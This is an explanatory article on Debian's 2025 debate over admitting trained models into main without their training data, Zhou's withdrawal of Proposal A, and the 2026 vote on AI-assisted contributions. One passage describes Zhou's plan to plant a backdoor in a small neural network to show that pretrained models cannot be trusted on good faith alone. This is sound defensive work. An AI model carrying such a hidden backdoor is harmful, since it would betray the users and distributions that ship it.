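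Under Mahinovs's text, Debian would no longer have to host or license the data, which removes most of Allbery's practical problems. But a description of web pages is of little use once the pages have changed or gone, whereas a compiler's temporary files can be regenerated from the source code. Mahinovs conceded that his text might not guarantee a fully reproducible rebuild, and said the benefit was being able to make a new version with newer data. That is less useful to an auditor, who would have to fetch the original data to look for tampering.

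### A spam filter and a face tracker

Hartman used the example of a spam filter, which many developers run on their own mail servers. The spam filter rspamd includes two small models, one of which estimates how likely a message is to be spam from the words in it. Users train the models by marking messages. In an email of 5 May, Hartman admitted to not keeping all the messages used for training. Hartman changes the filter by adjusting the existing model, so the weights are clearly the preferred form for modification. Hartman thought a package of such a filter should count as free if it included whatever training mail its maker still had.

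Ansgar pointed out that this mail would then need a free licence, and neither spammers nor ordinary correspondents attach one. Hartman conceded the point. Under his option, the filter could be free if its maker had deleted the mail. If the maker had kept it, the ftpmasters would have to decide whether the mail gave the maker a better form for modifying the filter than everyone else had. Oddly, this rewards people for destroying their data.

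Allbery thought the filter was not free software and did not belong in main. Allbery did not think that made it bad, and had one too. Debian's own bug database and mailing list archives are not clearly free either, and other projects can distribute useful things that Debian cannot.

Hartman wrote on 7 May that this "hit me hard", and added, "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong." To Hartman, software freedom meant a set of standards that people could achieve. Debian had often rejected programs whose owners refused to free them, but somebody else could always write a free replacement. Nobody can do this for a good spam filter, because spammers own the copyright in the spam used to train it and have no reason to license that spam to the people blocking them. A developer could train a filter on freely licensed mail alone, but Hartman expected it to work much worse. Hartman would have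 accepted a new section of the archive for models, without the stigma of non-free.

Hartman assumes in reply that the filter has to come already trained. After the withdrawal, jond (2025), in *untrained models can still be useful*, described getting fantastic results very quickly from crm114, a mail filter that Debian ships untrained. Glaser, writing as mirabilos (2025) in *Bayesian filters…*, said that training only meant pressing a button on misfiled messages. NYKevin replied that this takes days or weeks, that proprietary vendors spare their customers the trouble, and that free software should not be forced to offer something worse. Allbery's rule would therefore make spam filters in Debian less convenient, but it would not keep them out.

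The same answer does not work for Clint Adams's hypothetical face tracker, because nobody could reasonably ask a disabled user who needs it to train it first. Josefsson thought that Mahinovs's text would allow the program and its Disney-trained model into main if a skilled person could make an equivalent model from a description. Josefsson did not want this outcome but found it consistent with Debian's decision to include non-free firmware in its installer.

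Hartman worked out how his own option applies to the spam filter, and Josefsson worked out how Mahinovs's applies to the face tracker. The other results below follow from the options' wording.

| Text | Spam filter trained on private mail | Face tracker trained on Disney films |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Not in main | Not in main |
| Glaser | Not in main; in non-free only if the use of the mail was lawful | Not in main; in non-free only if the use of the films was lawful |
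| Hartman | Could be in main if the maker deleted the mail; otherwise the ftpmasters decide | The ftpmasters decide, because the makers kept the images |
| Mahinovs | In main, with a full description of the mail | In main, with a full description of the images |

### Does a model inherit the copyright of its data?

Glaser and Mahinovs based their texts on opposite views of copyright law. Mahinovs held that a legal break occurs during training, so that a model derives from the training software but not from the data. In a message sent after the withdrawal, Mahinovs argued that neither the number of words in the GPL nor a table of how often each word occurs is a derived work of its text. On this view, training only collects more elaborate statistics, and once a single step has destroyed the copyrighted expression, the copyright cannot return.

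Glaser thought of a model as a lossy compression of its data, like a photograph saved at low quality. When Josefsson questioned this, Glaser cited research that had extracted recognisable training data from ChatGPT. Wouter Verhelst also pointed to models' ability to reproduce copyrighted works almost word for word. This seriously weakens the word-count analogy, because nobody can recover the GPL from a count of its words. Mahinovs had acknowledged in his own rationale that Debian might need protections against such "regurgitation".

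Mahinovs also took the lack of successful lawsuits as a sign that the law was on his side, and said that even Disney had not sued. Simon Richter replied on 2 May that AI companies take care not to offend anyone with a large legal department, and suggested asking ChatGPT for a picture of Mickey Mouse. Verhelst noted that The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and that many other copyright owners could not afford to.

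Courts have since ruled on parts of the question. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. That November a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that models that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that a model that stores no copies of its training images is not an infringing copy.

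A favourable ruling would still not make a model free in Debian's sense. Verhelst argued that Debian must obey the law but can set stricter rules, and that it already counts drawings and office documents as source code. Allbery gave the example of a model that recognises cats. Training it on other people's photographs is probably fair use, but Debian could not redistribute the labelled photographs under a free licence, so the model would have no source. Allbery considered language models worse, and unethical to train without consent, because their makers want them to produce work that competes with the originals.

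### Programs written with AI help

In Glaser's view of copyright, AI output derives from the training data, so it can be no freer than the model that produced it, as he wrote in his first clause. On 25 April geofft pointed out that a program written with the help of GitHub Copilot or Cursor could then never enter main, whatever its licence. Geofft assumed that at least one package in Debian already contained such code. Debian would have to make every upstream refuse AI-assisted contributions, and perhaps search all the code written since these tools appeared.

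Geofft also thought the principle was dangerous for free software. Developers often study how a proprietary system behaves and write a compatible free program, which is legal because the facts they learn are not copyrightable. If Debian stretched the idea of a derived work to cover all AI output, this practice would be harder to defend. Geofft suggested that Debian could refuse AI-generated code because it conflicts with the project's goals, without making any claim about copyright.

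Another reader asked whether a student who learned from proprietary software would be tainted too. Glaser answered that copyright law requires a human author, and that everything a machine does to its inputs is mechanical derivation. NYKevin objected that courts do not define derived works this way. In the United States, the copyright owner must show that a particular work is substantially similar to a particular original. Glaser replied that nobody was suing for infringement, and that for deciding what Debian would accept, it was enough that the outputs as a whole derive from the inputs as a whole.

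That reply defends Debian's right to make the rule but does not address the code already in the archive. Glaser kept the rule in both revisions. He resubmitted the text in February 2026, during a new debate about AI-assisted contributions. In it he added that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers training a model for analysis, unless the owner has opted out, but does not cover using a model to produce output. The developers did not adopt his rule. In August 2026 they voted to let contributors use generative AI "responsibly", according to Slashdot's *Debian Decides* (2026).

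## The argument over timing, the withdrawal, and what followed (May 2025 to December 2026)

Hartman and Mahinovs posted their options only days before the discussion had to end, which raised the question of whether developers had had enough time to decide on the rule. Debian was also in the freeze before trixie, its next release, which raised the separate question of when the rule would start to apply.

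### The freeze and the three-week limit

Proposal A had no effective date. If it had passed during the freeze and applied at once, every package in main with a non-compliant model would have gained a serious bug just before the release. McVittie, who had asked how many packages this would affect, also asked whether the rule would apply immediately or only to forky, the release after trixie.

Charles Plessy suggested an exemption for a number of years or releases, perhaps only for software already in trixie. He wrote that this would be "cheap to write, accept and act on". Glaser put similar exemptions into his revised text, but Zhou added none to Proposal A. Plessy was not asking Debian to give up the principle. He recalled that Debian had helped persuade the makers of Qt, a widely used programming library, to change their licence in 2000, and wrote that there were battles Debian could win.

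Developers had reformed their voting rules in a resolution that began in 2021, and discussion could now last only about three weeks. An exemption would not have given anyone more time to write a rival option. Discussion of Proposal A began on 21 April. The project secretary, Kurt Roeckx, who runs Debian's votes, announced the proposal to the wider project eleven days later, on 2 May. Within half an hour, Julien Puydt replied that the link in the announcement led to a broken page.

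Hartman mentioned the late announcement when he posted his alternative on 5 May. He asked for sponsors immediately, in case there was no time to improve the wording first, but said he would be "delighted" if the project took more time before voting.

### Was the proposal premature?

The same day, Andrey Rakhmatullin responded to a complaint that three weeks was too short by asking whether Zhou had called for the vote too early. Rakhmatullin thought the 2021 reform showed that developers did not want discussions to last months. On this view, people should do the slow work before anyone formally proposes a resolution.

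Zhou answered that Proposal A was mature and only the possible alternatives were premature. Zhou did not want to give opponents too little time, but the discussions had started seven years earlier, and Zhou had announced the plan widely. Zhou suggested that if nobody had produced a Proposal B, one might be very hard to write. Zhou leaned towards going ahead.

The inference about Proposal B was weak, because Hartman posted a Proposal B that day and Mahinovs posted another the next. People could evidently write such proposals once they felt they had to. But Zhou was right about the warnings, and the February draft had even contained a Proposal B.

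Jeremy Bícha quoted this exchange. He thought the project lacked the information to vote, and still would after a week's delay, which he took to be the longest possible. He did not know whether the rule affected existing packages or when it would start to apply. He advised Zhou to ask the project leader for an extra week and then withdraw the proposal at once. Zhou could resubmit it later, with a new discussion period of two to three weeks.

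### Sponsors for the rival options

Proposal A had eight sponsors and each rival needed five. None of the rivals got there:

| Option | Developers known to have backed it |
|---|---|
| Hartman's | Zacchiroli |
| Mahinovs's | Hartman |
| Glaser's | Josefsson; Thomas Goirand promised to |

Zacchiroli sponsored Hartman's option because he thought voters needed an alternative, though he did not yet know how he would rank it against Proposal A. Goirand found Glaser's text much clearer than Zhou's, but was travelling without the cryptographic key that developers use to sign such messages. One of Zhou's sponsors answered that the text for the vote was much shorter than the email that contained it.

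Mahinovs had also labelled his option a draft by mistake. Hartman warned him on 7 May that the deadline was close and that he should make it formal immediately, so Mahinovs asked the secretary to treat it as official. Hartman's own text was unfinished. He wrote that day that it needed a fix for developers who can publish only a description of their training data, and he considered deleting its last sentence. He thought neither option had enough support to go forward.

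Zacchiroli suggested merging the two texts to reach five sponsors more easily. Hartman disagreed because nobody had offered to sponsor a merged text but not the existing ones. Debian's voters rank the options, so similar options do not split the vote as they would in an ordinary election, and Hartman preferred to make the differences clear. Mahinovs agreed with him.

Some participants did not want to adopt any of the options yet. One saw arguments both for and against having a spam filter in main without its training data, but called any vote premature and planned to rank further discussion above every proposal.

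### Zhou's reasons for withdrawing

Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) concluded that the community was "underprepared" and that a vote would produce a less convincing result. Most of the message explained what was missing and how Zhou hoped to provide it.

Zhou now accepted that people with other views had had too little time, despite the warnings. Without their options on the ballot, a victory for Proposal A would not show that developers preferred it to the alternatives. Zhou invited anyone interested to keep working on an Option B, C or D, and offered to agree on a starting date with them so nobody would have to rush.

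The next problem was the packages. Zhou had meant the resolution to settle only a question of interpretation, but had learned that people were unsure how to vote because they did not know what it would do in practice. Zhou therefore planned a rough scan of all the source packages in Debian and sketched a program for it. The program would open each package and sort every file as follows:

1. If the file is plain text in a data format such as JSON or XML and contains more than 1,000 numbers, a person checks it. The program skips other text files.
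2. If the file is binary and in a format that often holds arrays of numbers, such as .safetensors, .pth or .npy, a person checks it.
3. If the file is binary and in a format known not to hold models, such as PDF, the program skips it.
4. If the program does not recognise a binary format, a person checks the file.

Zhou asked whether a tool like this already existed and otherwise intended to write one, perhaps with volunteers to share the checking.

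The scan would have given McVittie and Bícha an incomplete list of candidates. RNNoise's weights have circulated as C source code, which is plain text, so the scan would have missed them unless Zhou had also counted C as a data format. It might also have flagged too many binary files, leaving the volunteers to check every file in an unfamiliar format. They would still have had to find out where each model came from, as Zacchiroli had done for GNU Backgammon.

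Zhou's last reason was that most people assume the makers of ready-made models acted in good faith. To test this assumption, Zhou planned to plant a backdoor in a small neural network. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, would be powerful enough, and the training software and dataset were already in main. Zhou would then ask people to repair the model by changing its matrices and vectors, since some developers held that these were the preferred form of modification.

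Such a demonstration would make Allbery's warning about tampering concrete, and anyone could repeat it with software from Debian. But it would fairly test Hartman's position only if people could repair the model by fine-tuning as well as by editing its numbers, because Hartman had never suggested editing them by hand. It also could not show how many published models have backdoors. Zhou was more concerned about what would happen if Debian shipped one. Many other systems are built on Debian, so a bad model in main would reach them too.

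Zhou expected all this to take perhaps a couple of months. Zhou could not attend DebConf, Debian's annual conference, but offered to join online if somebody held a discussion there.

### The "conditional" withdrawal

Zhou withdrew Proposal A on the condition that it would still go on the ballot if another option gained enough sponsors at the last minute. Otherwise, developers might have had to choose between a rival text and "None of the above", without the proposal that started the debate.

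Branden Robinson praised Zhou's handling of the subject but doubted that the constitution allowed a conditional withdrawal. Robinson argued that an option is either eligible for the ballot or not, and that the process is more predictable if the secretary has little discretion in deciding which. A conditional withdrawal might force the secretary to rule formally on what the constitution means.

Robinson quoted the rule on withdrawals. When a proposer withdraws an option, another developer has 24 hours to take over as proposer before the option comes off the draft ballot. If only the default option, "None of the above", is left, the resolution is cancelled. Any of Proposal A's eight sponsors could therefore have taken it over, but only within a day. Robinson thought this was enough protection, because if somebody tried to exploit the gap, others would object and voters would probably choose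 further discussion. If voters did not, a new resolution could reverse the result.

About two and a half hours after Zhou's message, Hartman (2025) formally withdrew his text too, in *Withdrawing my option*. This made an accidental vote less likely, even though his text did not have enough sponsors to be on the ballot. Mahinovs's and Glaser's options did not have enough either. Nobody took over Proposal A, and the resolution ended without a vote. Debian's page for the resolution still shows the single option, with a link to Zhou's withdrawal.

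Hartman was sorry that Zhou had spent months encouraging people to learn about the subject and then had to stop "because the rest of us are not ready". He had been in that position himself and found it very frustrating. Allbery thought withdrawing was the right decision and told Zhou not to see it as a personal failure. In his experience, people often do not engage with an issue until somebody formally proposes a resolution, and then they voice opinions that earlier preparation had not brought out. He said that he, too, had not thought the matter through as well as he had believed.

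Allbery's explanation suggests that Rakhmatullin's advice was hard to put into practice. Zhou had asked for comments in February and received some, but the detailed arguments about Backgammon, spam filters and fine-tuning came only in response to the formal proposal, when the three-week limit already applied. Bícha suggested withdrawing and resubmitting the proposal, which would allow a longer discussion without changing the rules.

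### What happened to the plans

The argument continued on the list for at least another week. On 15 May or shortly after, Jonas Smedegaard corrected "preferred form of modification" to "preferred form for modification" and noted that Debian had not coined the phrase.

Robinson wanted the work to continue there rather than at DebConf, because he thought Debian already made too many decisions in unrecorded conversations. It is unclear whether anyone held a session on Zhou's proposal at DebConf that summer, or whether Zhou ever ran the scan. As of December 2026, there was no known backdoor demonstration by Zhou and no known resubmission of Proposal A.

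In the meantime, the people who review new packages still had to decide about models case by case, which Zhou had wanted to avoid. Four days after the withdrawal, Andreas Tille, then Debian's project leader, explained in *Bits from the DPL* (Tille, 2025) his proposal to reorganise this work by splitting the ftpmasters into two teams once trixie was out. One team would check new packages against the DFSG and the other would run the archive's software. Tille also wanted the teams to tell developers regularly what policies they applied. That could make decisions about models easier to follow, but it would not settle how reviewers should treat missing training data.

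Pappacoda raised the subject again in November 2025, in the talk about why users could not yet install a large language model from Debian. Three months later the developers began a long argument about AI, but mainly about their own use of it.

### A different question in 2026

In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum opened a discussion on a resolution to allow AI-assisted contributions, such as patches or translations that developers produce with a language model. Gunnar Wolf objected that "AI" covered too many things, including the chess and image-editing packages that contain trained models. Nussbaum replied that models in the archive were "an entirely different topic" and belonged to the resolution withdrawn the year before.

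The questions are different because developers can use a model that Debian does not distribute, and Debian can distribute a model that no developer uses to write code. Nussbaum did see one possible connection, which was that voters could treat contributions differently depending on how free the tools behind them were. He put Claude Code, a proprietary program that sends requests to a company's closed models, at one extreme. The other extreme was an open source program running an open-weights model, such as Mistral's Devstral 2, on a computer that the developer or a friendly organisation controls. He doubted that the distinction would be useful in the resolution, and said no other project with a similar policy had made it.

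Glaser's text linked the two questions with a rule that AI output can be no freer than the model. He resubmitted it on 26 February and asked defenders of AI not to reply, complaining that Mahinovs had derailed the discussion the first time. Goirand wanted looser rules for non-free, and Glaser suggested that they agree on a text or offer two versions. Glaser warned that he had little time for the work.

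Ansgar replied that the rule would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, the LLVM compiler tools and everything that depends on them, probably even from non-free, and asked what the plan was. Geofft had raised the same problem in April 2025, but Ansgar named software that Debian cannot do without. The list's index for that month shows no other reply to Glaser (Debian, 2026).

The formal discussion began on 23 July, and voting ran from 15 to 28 August. This time the ballot had eight options, each with at least six sponsors. The discussion period again lasted about three weeks, but developers had been arguing about the subject since February, and several options clearly drew on one another. Zhou had hoped for that kind of preparation in 2025.

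Debian's results show how many voters ranked each option above or below "None of the above":

| Option | Main effect | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI-assisted contributions in the Social Contract | 144 | 257 |
| 2 | Allow them on conditions, including disclosure of substantial use | 267 | 139 |
| 3 | Reject language models as far as practical | 176 | 230 |
| 4 | Allow them in Debian's own work, with labels | 259 | 146 |
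| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI tools | 281 | 126 |
| 6 | Encourage people to avoid them, but leave the choice to contributors | 276 | 133 |
| 7 | Ban AI output in direct contributions, but allow AI for research and analysis | 213 | 192 |
| 8 | Discourage language models because of climate damage | 225 | 176 |

Option 5 won, beating each of the others head to head. The closest was option 2, which lost by 203 votes to 148. Option 1 would have changed the Social Contract, so it needed three times as many votes for it as against it. It did not get even a simple majority. At least 409 of the 1,045 developers voted, or about 39 per cent.

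Under the winning text, contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. Debian encourages them to say when they have used AI but does not require it. They should not give confidential information to outside AI services without permission, and should consult other developers before making automated changes to many packages. The text takes no position on whether AI output derives from copyrighted works. It therefore leaves Glaser's legal argument unanswered, though it rejects the special rule he based on it.

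None of the eight options says whether a model can enter main without its training data. Option 1 explicitly excluded "AI-related software" from its ban, and the winning text says only that Debian's existing policies on licensing and software freedom continue to apply. In 2025, developers had been unable to agree on what those policies mean for models.

People's views on one question also do not predict their views on the other. Kastner, Röhling and Urlichs had sponsored Zhou's strict rule for models, then sponsored the permissive option 5. Pappacoda, another of Zhou's sponsors, backed option 3, which asked everyone to avoid language models. Sponsoring an option does not always mean preferring it, as Zacchiroli had shown in 2025, but the first three evidently saw no contradiction in keeping a model out of main while letting their colleagues write code with one.
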